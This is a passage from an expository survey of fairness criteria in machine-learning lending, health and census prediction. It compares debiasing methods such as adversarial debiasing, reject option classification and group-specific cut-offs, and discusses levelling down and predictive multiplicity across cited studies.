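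### Why a justified criterion can fail once enforced

Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness criteria are especially vulnerable to it. A gap between groups may be good evidence of unfairness, but of the many ways to close the gap, not all remove the unfairness.

In their medical example, a disease is equally common in two groups but harder to detect in the second, whose members more often have no symptoms. A preventive treatment helps people who would get the disease but has severe side effects for everyone who takes it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people in each group will fall ill, and the model correctly identifies 80 in the first group and 40 in the second, with no false alarms. Since the true rates are equal, demographic parity looks like the right criterion, and the model fails it. To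 satisfy it, doctors would have to treat 40 more people from the second group, with no evidence about which ones. Only 60 of the remaining 960 will fall ill, so two or three of the 40 would benefit and the rest would get the side effects without benefiting. Checking for demographic parity reveals a problem, but enforcing it does little to fix that problem.

Whether enforcement helps also depends on what people have a moral claim to. In hiring, Weerts and colleagues assume that everyone who applies is qualified enough to benefit from an interview. Equal interview rates then distribute that benefit equally, at least roughly, though an interview may be worth more to someone who is out of work, and a fair first round does not make the later rounds fair.

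A loan benefits only someone who can repay it. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) describes how applicants can lose in two ways. Someone wrongly refused a loan misses a chance to improve their position, while someone who borrows and cannot repay is left with debt and worse access to credit for years. Suppose a bank approves 100 people from each of two groups, and 90 repay in one group but only 70 in the other. The approval rates are equal, but three times as many people in the second group are left with debt they cannot repay. A lender's obligation to applicants is therefore closer to "a loan if you can repay it" than to "a loan", which counts in favour of criteria that take repayment into account.

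Kozodoi and colleagues recommend equalised odds for this reason. Across seven credit datasets, they found that lenders could reduce unfairness to a reasonable level at relatively low cost. This result is more encouraging than the loss of a fifth of the profit in the FICO study, perhaps because a reasonable level of unfairness is easier to reach than exact equality.

### Borrowers after the loan

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, used the same FICO data to estimate what the criteria do to borrowers' later credit scores. In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A refusal leaves it unchanged. If ρ is the chance of repaying, the average change for someone who gets a loan is

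75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

which is positive when ρ is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank makes money only when ρ is above 0.8.

| Chance of repaying | Bank's average profit | Average change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 75% | −0.25 | +18.75 |
| 60% | −1.0 | −15 |

The bank therefore stops lending before loans start to harm borrowers on average. When the chance of repayment is between two thirds and 0.8, an extra loan loses the bank money on average but helps the borrower, so a fairness rule that pushes the bank into this range does some good. If the rule pushes it much further, the riskiest borrowers can lose more than everyone else in the group gains.

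Liu and colleagues modelled a population of borrowers that was 18% Black and 82% white. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Because they were the smaller group, the common approval rate stayed near the most profitable rate for white borrowers, and the bank met it by lending to many Black applicants who were likely to default. When the bank lost ten times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, no criterion lowered the average. At that ratio the bank needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lends less to everyone, and equal approval rates no longer require it to lend to Black applicants with such low scores. Equal opportunity did not lower the average at either ratio. At four to one, its effect on Black borrowers' scores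 was similar to that of unconstrained lending.

Liu and colleagues showed that equal opportunity is not always the safer choice. In some populations it lowers a disadvantaged group's average score while demographic parity raises it. In others, equal opportunity leads the bank to lend less to that group than it would with no constraint. They also found that fairness criteria are more likely to help when a bank underestimates a group's ability to repay. Whether a criterion helps or harms thus depends partly on whether the measurement is faulty, which was also the question with the health-care score.

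The 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and a credit score is a narrow measure of how someone's life is going. The model leaves out what people did with the money. It also treats a refusal as harmless, which understates the harm to good borrowers who are turned down. The main point, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is that a rule based on counting approvals gives a lender no reason to care whether the people it approves can repay.

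### Equality that helps nobody

In the first example, the middle cut-off would have approved 70% of group A's repayers and, like the lottery, 20% of its defaulters. Under the lottery, one in ten of the group's repayers therefore lost a loan, and group B gained nothing. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that such levelling down is a normal result of how researchers define fairness, and that it is rarely justified.

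The paper's main example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. A hospital could correct this in two steps, which can be illustrated with invented numbers.

| Future cancers the model catches | White patients | Black patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 850 of 1,000 | 120 of 200 | 25 points |
| Lower cut-off for Black patients | 850 of 1,000 | 150 of 200 | 10 points |
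| Also a higher cut-off for white patients | 750 of 1,000 | 150 of 200 | 0 points |

The first step catches 30 more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Suppose that lowering that cut-off further would cause an unacceptable number of false alarms. The second step closes the remaining gap by missing 100 more cancers among white patients, without helping any Black patients. An auditor who looks only at the gap would still rate the last row as the fairest.

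Fairness software tends to combine the two steps. Most criteria require two rates to be equal but don't specify how high they should be, and the software looks for the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have borderline cases, so the software raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this when they ran tutorial examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. They also cite a computer vision study in which most methods improved equal opportunity by lowering every group's average true positive rate.

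Moral philosophers have long raised this objection against strict egalitarians, who value equality for its own sake. If equality is all that matters, a city could improve its housing policy by abolishing public housing, since nobody would then have more of it than anyone else. Many people find this absurd because they think an outcome cannot be better if it is better for nobody.

### How egalitarians reply

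Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are. They can say that the last row of the table is better in one respect, because it is more equal, and worse overall, because more people die. They can answer the objection this way, but only by conceding that the hospital should stop at the second row.

A stronger reply applies where people compete for something scarce. If a firm has ten interviews to give, rejecting one applicant makes room for another, so lowering the advantaged group's rate helps somebody. Weerts and colleagues distinguish résumé selection from disease detection on this basis, since a missed diagnosis in one group does not help the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept a similar case in college sport. Few colleges could fund women's teams at the level of their most prestigious men's teams, so some levelling down may be needed to reach a standard that does not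 depend on male privilege.

Levelling down can also put pressure on people who have the power to change things. When opponents sued to stop same-sex couples from marrying in Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the law was settled. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could likewise withhold an accurate model from a company until it worked acceptably for every group. Hardt and colleagues argue for equalised odds in a similar way, because under it a lender gains nothing from predicting well for one group until its predictions for the others are as good. This justifies refusing loans in the meantime only if the lender can improve its predictions and would lose enough profit to make it do so.

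The history of discrimination law also includes levelling down for the opposite purpose. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court allowed it. Black and white residents then had equal access, because there were no pools, but the city had shown Black residents that it would rather have no pools than share them. Levelling down to the same numbers can therefore express respect or contempt, depending on the reason for it. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that most levelling down in machine learning expresses neither. Developers don't intend it and usually don't notice it, because they report the gap between groups rather than the rate for each one.

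### Raising the lower rate instead

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose instead a minimum rate that every group must reach. Lowering a group's rate can never help satisfy this rule. They tested the rule on US census data with separate cut-offs for men and women. Standard demographic parity raised the women's rate of favourable decisions and lowered the men's. A minimum rate gave women the same increase without lowering the men's rate, and it kept more accuracy.

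The minimum rate still left a gap between the sexes. Closing it by raising the women's rate further reduced accuracy more than standard demographic parity did. So the developer still has to choose between some remaining inequality and more wrong decisions, and decide what minimum is acceptable. Raising one group's rate without lowering the other's also increases the total number of favourable decisions, which somebody must pay for.

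In lending, a minimum approval rate can also push a bank into making harmful loans. Liu and colleagues offer a rule that avoids this. The bank decides how much profit it is willing to give up, then lends to the disadvantaged group in the way that most raises that group's average score. With their figures, it would lend to everyone with at least a two thirds chance of repaying, or stop earlier if it reached its limit on lost profit. The rule doesn't compare the two groups, so it cannot lead to levelling down, but it may leave a large gap in approval rates. It also requires a good estimate of how loans affect people, which few lenders have.

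Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether a fairer policy might eventually pay for itself. In their model, a bank chooses cut-offs by minimising

(1 − λ) × the bank's loss + λ × unfairness

where λ is the weight it gives to fairness. They compare two measures of unfairness. The egalitarian one is the difference between the burdens of the two groups, and a bank can reduce it by refusing more people from the advantaged group. The other, which they call Rawlsian, is the burden of the worse-off group alone. A bank that reduces this measure never lowers any group's acceptance rate.

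Initially, a fairer policy means less profit for the bank. But the bank's lending decisions also affect the scores of its later applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that, under the Rawlsian measure, a bank that sets λ too low ends up worse off than it would have with a fairer policy. The proof assumes that accepting disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leaves them in a state that costs the bank less in future than if it had rejected them. By Liu and colleagues' figures, someone at the 80% break-even point gains 30 points on average from a loan, which suggests that this assumption is realistic. Under the egalitarian measure, the bank's gains from the disadvantaged group must also outweigh what it loses by turning away good customers from the other group. On FICO data, policies with a small weight on fairness did leave the bank worse off than fairer ones when its loss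 depended only on the people it accepted.

The result gives lenders a selfish reason to prefer a measure that rules out levelling down. Harmful loans remain a problem, because the measures of burden treat every acceptance as harmless to the applicant, even if the applicant later defaults. Valdrighi and colleagues also found that if the bank's loss depends on its accuracy, its later gains can come from borrowers becoming less able to repay, because people who are almost certain to default are easy to classify correctly.

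## The German credit experiment and who gains from each method

An experiment published in 2022 used German loan records to test whether two methods with the same fairness and accuracy are interchangeable. It compared adversarial debiasing, which acts during training, with reject option classification, which acts afterwards. The methods produced different decisions for dozens of applicants, and the experimenters concluded that choosing between them is partly an ethical decision.

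### How the two methods choose whom to change

Adversarial debiasing, which Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell published in 2018, sets a predictor of default against an adversary that predicts the applicant's group from the risk score alone. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce

predictor's error − λ × adversary's error

where λ is a weight that the developer sets. Suppose part-time work is more common among women and goes with default in the records. A predictor that relies on it gives women higher risk scores, so a high score tells the adversary that the applicant is probably a woman. Training therefore lowers the weight on part-time work. This helps people who work part-time, including men, and does little for a woman who works full-time.

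Reject option classification, from Kamiran, Karim and Zhang (2012), rests on the assumption that bias is most likely to affect decisions near the cut-off. If r is the risk score and θ a confidence level above 0.5, the method changes decisions only where

max(r, 1 − r) < θ

With θ = 0.6, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Women inside it get the loan and men inside it do not, which amounts to a separate cut-off for each group.

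In the invented figures below, the bank refuses anyone with a risk score above 0.5, and adversarial training lowers part-time workers' scores by 0.25.

| Applicant | Original risk | Original model | Reject option | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, full-time | 0.55 | Refused | Approved | Refused |
| Woman, part-time | 0.70 | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| Man, full-time | 0.45 | Approved | Refused | Approved |
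| Man, part-time | 0.70 | Refused | Refused | Approved |

Each method helps a different one of the two women. The results are less clear-cut in real training, because the predictor can shift weight to other features in ways nobody planned.

### Fifty-seven disagreements

The German credit data contain 1,000 loans with 20 attributes each. The experimenters added bias by linking default to gender, so that a woman had a 60% chance of appearing as a defaulter. They trained a logistic regression without gender as an input on 700 of the loans, corrected it with each method, and compared the results on the other 300. They measured fairness by predictive parity and reported that the two corrected models were equally fair and equally accurate.

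| Reject option | Adversarial debiasing | Applicants | Average commonality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Refuses | 53 | 1.85 |
| Refuses | Approves | 4 | 3.81 |

The commonality index is meant to show how typical a woman is of the women in the data. Each feature is either present or absent. To calculate a woman's index, take each feature she has, find the share of women who have it, and add up those shares. Suppose 80% of the women rent their homes, 60% work part-time and 10% own a business. A woman who only rents and works part-time scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and a woman who only owns a business scores 0.1.

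The four applicants whom only adversarial debiasing approved had a much higher average than the 53 whom only the reject option approved. The experimenters concluded that adversarial debiasing tends to pass over women who lack the group's common characteristics. The reject option helps everyone in the band, typical or not. The experimenters did not say which women should have priority, and thought the answer depends on the context. They warned that adversarial debiasing might overlook people who belong to several disadvantaged groups if the data contain few people like them.

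### How much the experiment shows

Four people are a small sample, but the gap between the averages is large compared with the spread within each set. The experimenters ran a significance test that allows for unequal sample sizes and got a p-value of 0.012. They also reported the same pattern with a different band and with stronger added bias. However, the test cannot rule out that training the adversarial model again would have produced a different four people.

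The index itself is a bigger problem. A woman who rents, works part-time and owns a business scores 1.5, more than the woman who only rents and works part-time, although owning a business makes her less typical. Each added feature raises the index, even if it is rare. The index also doesn't account for how common a feature is among men. If 80% of men rent too, renting gives the adversary no information about gender, yet it adds 0.8 to a woman's index. Adversarial debiasing should respond to how well features distinguish women from men, which the index doesn't measure.

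The index applies only to women, so the 57 applicants in the table were presumably all women. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 310 women in the full dataset, so a random test set of 300 would contain about 93. If so, the reject option approved 49 more women than adversarial debiasing did, about half of the women in the test. This difference seems more important than the one the experimenters stressed. Describing the 53 as untypical of women is also odd, because they were more than half of the women tested.

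The table also doesn't show who gained from either method, because it compares the two corrected models with each other, not with the original one. Some of the 53 may have been approved for a loan by the original model and lost it through adversarial debiasing, while others may have been refused at first and gained one through the reject option.

The added bias makes the claim of equal accuracy hard to interpret. The experimenters reported that it raised the correlation between being a woman and defaulting from −0.007 to about 0.18. But the recorded default rates, 35% for women and 28% for men, imply a starting correlation of about +0.08. Redrawing only the women's outcomes would have raised it to about 0.31. Redrawing everyone's, with a 60% chance of default for women and 40% for men, would give a value near 0.18. This fits the experimenters' general description of the procedure, in which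 the two groups' probabilities add up to 100%. If they did this, outcomes depended only on gender and chance, so nothing in an applicant's finances could predict repayment, and even the best possible model would be right only about 60% of the time.

The experimenters gave no figures for accuracy or fairness and said only that there was no material gap. If 60% of the women default, refusing 49 of them instead of approving them gives about ten more correct decisions, other things being equal. That is three percentage points of accuracy on 300 applicants, which some developers would call material. The choice of criterion is also open to doubt, because the experiment judged both methods by predictive parity, while an adversary that receives only the prediction pushes the model towards demographic parity, or equal approval rates.

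Even the gender labels are unreliable. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, explains that single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that many fairness studies have still derived sex from this variable. The experiment's "women" therefore probably include single men. The experiment can still compare two algorithms on an artificial group, but it can't show how real women in 1970s Germany would have fared.

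### Similar scores, different people

A wider study, *When mitigating bias is unfair*, avoids most of these problems. Krco, Laugel and colleagues used five datasets and compared each corrected model with the original, so they could see whose outcome each method changed. They tested the two methods from the German experiment and three others: separate cut-offs for each group; learning fair representations, which re-encodes the training data to remove information about the group; and exponentiated gradient reduction, which trains a series of models under changing penalties and combines them.

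They then calculated the overlap as the number of people affected by every method divided by the number affected by at least one. It was below 9% on all five datasets.

The low overlap somewhat overstates how much the methods differ, because a single method that is unusual or changes very few decisions can bring it close to zero. On credit-card data, the reject option changed 0.4% of decisions and exponentiated gradient reduction changed 18.4%, so the overlap could not have been above about 2% even if the second method had affected everyone the first did. On the COMPAS data and on US census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, the methods affected more similar numbers of people, so the low overlap does show that they affected different people.

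The scores were also less similar than the study's framing suggests. On four of the five datasets, including the census data, exponentiated gradient reduction was at least four percentage points less accurate than every other method reported. Comparing only the remaining methods is a fairer test. On the census data, the three in the table below had accuracies between 81.7% and 83.2%, and each brought the lower group's rate of favourable predictions to at least 90% of the higher group's.

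| Share predicted to earn more than $50,000 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Learning fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Reject option | 9.3% | 8.8% |

If a favourable prediction meant a loan, the first correction would double the number of women with loans. The reject option would leave that number unchanged and take loans away from two thirds of the men who had them. A developer who looked only at accuracy and demographic parity would find the three models nearly equal.

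Each method also changed some outcomes in ways that do not help parity. More than 37% of the changes that exponentiated gradient reduction made on the census data, and 15% of those that learning fair representations made, lowered a woman's outcome or raised a man's. Some of these changes may be a by-product of keeping the model accurate. Under nearly all the methods, the lower group's rate among people under about 26 stayed below half of the higher group's, though the reject option did slightly better.

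### The same method with opposite results

In the German experiment, the reject option gave women new approvals because it approved every woman in the band. In the wider study, it reached parity on four of the five datasets by levelling down, leaving the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions unchanged and lowering the other group's.

*Reranking individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) reports a third result, from running the reject option in IBM's toolkit on the same census data with default settings. The overall share of favourable predictions rose from 25% to 39%, and the share among women must have been at least a third, compared with 9% in the study by Krco and colleagues. Accuracy also differed, at 73% against 82%, so the two versions are not equivalent models, although they have the same name and both act after training.

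The experiment's results therefore depend heavily on its choice of one method for each stage. Even if the 57 disagreements were completely reliable, they would show only a difference between two particular programs with particular settings. Separate cut-offs are also a form of post-processing, and they can raise or lower whichever group the developer prefers. A developer can find out who gains only by running the actual program and counting the results for each group.

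*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that, across many methods, corrections for tabular data tend to lower the rate of positive predictions for the most privileged group and raise it for the least privileged. With two protected attributes, such as race and sex, gains and losses were about balanced for the second most privileged group. These results describe whole groups and do not show which members gain.

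### Reordering people within a group

Goethals and colleagues ranked everyone by score before and after each correction and counted how many pairs had changed places. Within the disadvantaged group, adversarial debiasing reversed between 4% and 13% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The reject option and separate cut-offs reversed none, because they use the original scores. Another in-processing method nearly reversed the whole ranking on a dataset of law students.

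A network retrained with no fairness goal would reorder some people too, so part of the effect is training noise. Some of the reordering may also make the ranking more accurate. On the census data, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen high-earning woman above a randomly chosen low-earning one rose from 81% to 83% with adversarial debiasing. On the COMPAS data, the same measure fell slightly for Black defendants.

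They also proved when reordering can be justified. If biased records understate every woman's chance of repaying by a tenth, the scores still rank women correctly, and a cut-off of 0.45 on those scores has the same effect as a cut-off of 0.5 on their true chances. If the records understate only mothers' chances, by 30%, a mother with a true chance of 0.60 gets a score of 0.42, while a childless woman with a true chance of 0.48 gets 0.48. A fair bank with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve the mother and refuse the other woman. No single cut-off for women can do that, because any cut-off low enough to approve the mother would also approve the childless woman.

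Reordering people within a group makes sense only if the bias affects some of them more than others. Otherwise, separate cut-offs can already achieve the best result. The theorem assumes that the scores are as accurate as the biased data allow, which real models rarely achieve. Under that assumption, it connects methods to beliefs more firmly than the German experiment does. To defend adversarial debiasing over separate cut-offs as a correction for bias, a developer has to believe that the bias is uneven within the group. That belief is not sufficient, because the method has no information about which women are mothers and may promote the wrong women.

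### Variation between training runs

Predictive multiplicity also arises within a single method. Training usually starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and a different seed can produce a different model with the same scores. Krco and colleagues trained each method ten times and recorded whose outcomes changed every time. The results below are for demographic parity on the census data.

| Method | Outcomes changed in an average run | Changed in all ten runs |
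|---|---|---|
| Learning fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.9% | 0.06% |
| Reject option | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Separate cut-offs | 8.6% | 8.5% |

The reject option looks perfectly stable because it follows a fixed rule and started from the same original model each time. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) varied the original model's seed instead. For about half of the people, the reject option's outputs then differed much more between seeds than the original scores did, partly because the reject option outputs decisions rather than scores.

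Long and colleagues show why a fairness requirement can increase the disagreement between acceptable models rather than reduce it. In their example, the most accurate cut-off produces a gap in error rates of 0.15, which exceeds the limit of 0.10. The developer has to move the cut-off, and moving it up or down turns out to be equally accurate and equally fair. The requirement therefore replaces one best model with two, and the decision for people between the two cut-offs depends on which one the developer happens to pick.

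In their experiment on predicting school performance, about half of the students had consistent predictions across random seeds after a fairness correction, but for 20% the prediction was close to a coin flip. They also proved that equal accuracy for every group does not by itself limit how often models give the same person conflicting predictions. For example, ten models could each be wrong about a different tenth of every group. All ten would be 90% accurate for each group, yet every person would get a conflicting prediction from one of them.

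Real models seldom come near that extreme. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool used in Catalan prisons, using records of more than 17,000 releases. They built 78 simple scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates. Two systems chosen at random agreed about a given prisoner 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70% of prisoners. Most disagreements were close to the cut-off, although the systems gave quite different weights to the same features.

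The result shows that the amount of arbitrariness has to be measured for each system, but because all 78 came from one search procedure, it does not show that methods from different stages would agree. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that fairness scores can also vary with the random seed. Two methods might therefore look equally fair by luck in a single training run like the one in the German experiment.

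### Whether different effects amount to a commitment

The choice of method affects who gets a loan, but so does the choice of random seed, and nobody would infer a view about justice from that. The choice of method can reveal such a view only if there is a consistent pattern in who gains, which someone could give as a reason for choosing that method.

The reject option has such a pattern once its settings are fixed. The version that approves women in the band gives them the benefit of the doubt in close cases. A bank can defend this by arguing that small biases change the outcome only in close cases. A critic can answer that the women whom biased records harmed most are far from the cut-off and get nothing. The two disagree about who should have priority, and a bank that adopts the rule takes a side, knowingly or not.

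People could also disagree about whether the pattern proposed for adversarial debiasing in the German credit experiment is fair. If lenders discriminate by stereotype, women who fit the stereotype have suffered most and perhaps deserve the correction most. Women who do not fit it could object that they are women too. But the evidence for the pattern is weak. When Krco and colleagues compared the people whom different methods affected, they found clear differences in one run, for example in marital status and education, but these were not consistent after retraining. They also found that most methods, not only the reject option, mainly change outcomes near the cut-off, which makes the contrast between typical and borderline cases less clear.

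The experimenters' conclusion seems right about some methods but too strong as a claim about pipeline stages. A bank that chooses a particular form of the reject option commits itself to a rule about whom to favour. If it chooses adversarial debiasing instead, it commits itself at most to the belief that bias is uneven within the group, and it leaves much of the selection to chance.

A developer who knows this and goes ahead has accepted the chance element and is answerable for it. In that sense, accepting it is a value judgement. But this failing differs from favouring the wrong people and calls for a different remedy. The bank never had a view about who is owed what, so it has none to change. It needs either a reason for the selection or a fair way of selecting without one.

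How urgent this is depends on how the predictions are used and how widely. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that there is little evidence on whether arbitrary differences between models affect decisions when people make the final choice. Creel and Hellman have argued that arbitrary decisions become a more serious wrong when many institutions rely on the same system, because the same people are then refused everywhere.

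### A reason, a lottery or an average

A random seed is a poor kind of lottery because nobody publishes the odds, one draw decides every case, and an applicant who reapplies next month faces the same draw. A proper lottery among borderline applicants would give them known chances. It would suit people whose claims are equal, though middling scores do not establish that. Singh and Castillo add that the people affected often dislike randomisation.

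Averaging removes most of the dependence on the seed. Long and colleagues combined up to 30 corrected models and found that the combined scores varied no more than those of the uncorrected models, while the gaps in error rates stayed small. But someone still has to choose whether to average models corrected by adversarial debiasing or by the reject option. A combination of many models is also harder to explain to a rejected applicant.

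Singh and Castillo give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 systems assigns, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with their single models, which were trained without the search for fairer ones, this rule lowered the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They acknowledge the harm to public safety. Another drawback is that adding systems to the set can only make the rule more lenient, so the length of the computer search affects how many prisoners count as low risk.

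The same principle works less well for a bank. If the bank approves anyone whom at least one model would approve, it lends to more people near the cut-off, and those who cannot repay end up worse off. A prisoner given a wrongly low risk score is not harmed in that way, though the public may be.

Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, suggest a reason that sounds more neutral. They would change as few decisions as possible and explain each kind of change, so that experts who had checked the old model need not start again. They prove that a given number of changes gets closest to demographic parity if the changes are either all new approvals for the disadvantaged group or all new refusals for the other group. The sizes of the groups determine which works better.

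| Starting point | Approve more women | Refuse more men |
|---|---|---|
| 100 women, 20 approved; 300 men, 120 approved | 20 changes | 60 changes |
| 300 women, 60 approved; 100 men, 40 approved | 60 changes | 20 changes |

In both of these invented banks, 20% of women and 40% of men start with a loan. If accuracy is ignored, a rule of making the fewest changes equalises these rates by giving loans to 20 women in the first bank and taking loans from 20 men in the second, where no woman gains anything. Minimising changes is sensible for an engineer who has to revalidate the model, but it doesn't explain to the women in the second bank why the rates were equalised without giving any of them a new loan.

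## US census experiments on whether the stage matters

Two experiments on US census data looked at models' overall accuracy and fairness, but not at which individuals gain. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models and found that setting separate cut-offs for each group did at least as well as every pre-processing and in-processing method they tested. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, varied routine decisions about data and evaluation, and got fairness scores ranging from the best possible to the worst possible. Both teams used the Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and measured fairness by the equalised odds gap between racial groups, which is the larger of the differences in true positive rates and in false positive rates.

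### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Hardt and colleagues proposed group cut-offs in 2016, and hundreds of later papers offered methods meant to improve on them. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors distorted the comparisons.

One error was to start from different models. If a researcher builds an in-processing method on a strong type of model and applies group cut-offs to a weak one, the in-processing method may win only because its model was better. The other error was to allow different amounts of inequality. Researchers usually set group cut-offs for exact equality, while many other methods leave a small gap, which costs less accuracy. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a program that finds the most accurate cut-offs for any permitted gap r, so that for every pair of groups

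|TPR₁ − TPR₂| ≤ r and |FPR₁ − FPR₂| ≤ r

The researchers dealt with the different starting models through a procedure they call unprocessing. They took a model trained under a fairness goal, kept its scores and discarded its cut-off. They then chose the cut-off for each group that gave the most accurate decisions, however large the gap became. The resulting accuracy shows how good the underlying scores are. The invented figures below compare an ordinary model with one from an in-processing method.

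| | Ordinary model | In-processing model |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 80% accurate, gap of 20 points | 78% accurate, gap of 3 points |
| After unprocessing | 80% accurate, gap of 20 points | 79% accurate, gap of 18 points |
| With group cut-offs for a gap of 3 points | 78.5% accurate | 78% accurate |

In the first row, one model is more accurate and the other is fairer, so neither is clearly better. Unprocessing shows that the ordinary model has the better scores. Cruz and Hardt expected the model with the best scores to remain the most accurate at every permitted gap, as it does in the last row.

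### Results from 11,000 models

The experiments covered five prediction tasks: income, commuting time, public health insurance, changes of address and employment. Each dataset had between 600,000 and 2.3 million records. Every task was run twice, once with the four largest racial groups and once with only Black and white people. A medical survey of about 49,000 people brought the total to 11 scenarios.

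Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models in each scenario. They combined four ordinary types of model with five fairness methods, two that change the data and three that change the training, and trained each of the 20 combinations 50 times with different settings. They then picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without looking at its fairness, and set group cut-offs on it for each permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point.

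In all 11 scenarios, this one model matched or beat the other 999 at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The two pre-processing methods did worst. One of them, learning fair representations, produced small gaps but greatly reduced accuracy. Exponentiated gradient reduction, an in-processing method, was among the better ones but took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Hardt co-invented the best-performing method, but the code and detailed results are public.

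The most accurate model was always a form of gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. With four racial groups, it was a model with no fairness method applied on only two of the five census tasks. On commuting and employment, the best scores came from a model trained on data that a pre-processing method had altered to remove correlations with race, and on changes of address they came from an in-processing method. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods helped by producing more accurate scores, and suggest that extra computing time may be one reason. The experiment shows that once a developer has the best available scores, group cut-offs can provide whatever balance of accuracy and equalised odds the developer wants, but it does not show that work at the earlier stages is useless.

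### Why scores and groups are enough

The result agrees with the theorem by Hardt and colleagues that group cut-offs on a nearly optimal score are nearly optimal. The reason is easiest to see with a perfect score, which nobody could improve by looking at the other features again.

Take everyone in one group with a score of 0.6. Any method, at any stage, approves some share of them. Whichever people it picks, on average 60% of those it approves will repay. The group's error rates therefore depend only on the share approved at each score. If w(s) is the proportion of the group with score s, d(s) is the share of them approved and p is the group's base rate, then

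TPR = Σ w(s) × d(s) × s / p

FPR = Σ w(s) × d(s) × (1 − s) / (1 − p)

Neither formula uses the borrower's job, address or other features. Someone who knows only scores and groups can match the error rates of any other method by approving the same share of borrowers at each score as that method does, using a lottery if necessary. Post-processing can therefore reach any combination of error rates that another method can.

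The argument fails if the score has lost useful information. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs such a case. In one version, half of the people repay, group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time, and one other feature matches it 80% of the time in both groups. A model that gives only yes-or-no answers is most accurate when it predicts from the group alone, so it approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Adjusting those answers can satisfy equalised odds only by ignoring them, which leaves decisions that are right half of the time. A model trained to be fair would satisfy equalised odds by using the other feature, and it would be right 80% of the time.

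If the first model had given probabilities instead, it would have kept the information from both sources. Its scores would be 97% or 69% in one group and 31% or 3% in the other, depending on the feature. A cut-off between each group's two scores then gives the same decisions as the model trained to be fair. But Woodworth and colleagues showed that probabilities are not enough if the model is too simple to use both sources. They concluded that developers generally have to build fairness into training. Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models, perhaps because gradient boosting comes close to the best possible score on this kind of data.

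### How far the result extends

Cruz and Hardt tested only equalised odds. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, proved a similar result for many other criteria, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and rules that prioritise the worse-off group. For each criterion, the best trade-offs come from group-specific cut-offs on people's true probabilities, whichever stage produces the decisions. Their proof covers one fairness measure at a time, so it excludes equalised odds, which requires two rates to match.

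The census data are tables with well-defined columns. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where a model's scores may be much further from the best possible. The margins of error were wide on the medical survey, which was far smaller than the census datasets. They tested only five fairness methods, which did not include adversarial debiasing or reweighing.

The most serious practical limit of group cut-offs is that they require knowing each person's group at the moment of decision. Some in-processing methods need group data only for training. Wilms and Heitz ran one of these on census income data and found that it had learned approximate group cut-offs from the other features. It was less accurate than explicit cut-offs at every level of fairness they compared. The missing group data cannot fully explain this, because the method was also less accurate with no fairness requirement,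 when the best cut-off is the same for both groups.

### What this means for the choice of stage

These results support part of the engineering view. If a lender has tabular data, is allowed to use group membership and wants equalised odds, accuracy is no reason to prefer one stage to another, as long as the scores are good. Someone who prefers in-processing needs a different reason, such as a moral or legal objection to using race in individual decisions. Leaving race out of those decisions can reduce accuracy or fairness.

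The reasoning behind these results treats applicants in the same group with the same score as equivalent, regardless of which of them gets the loan, so the results do not make the stages interchangeable for individual applicants.

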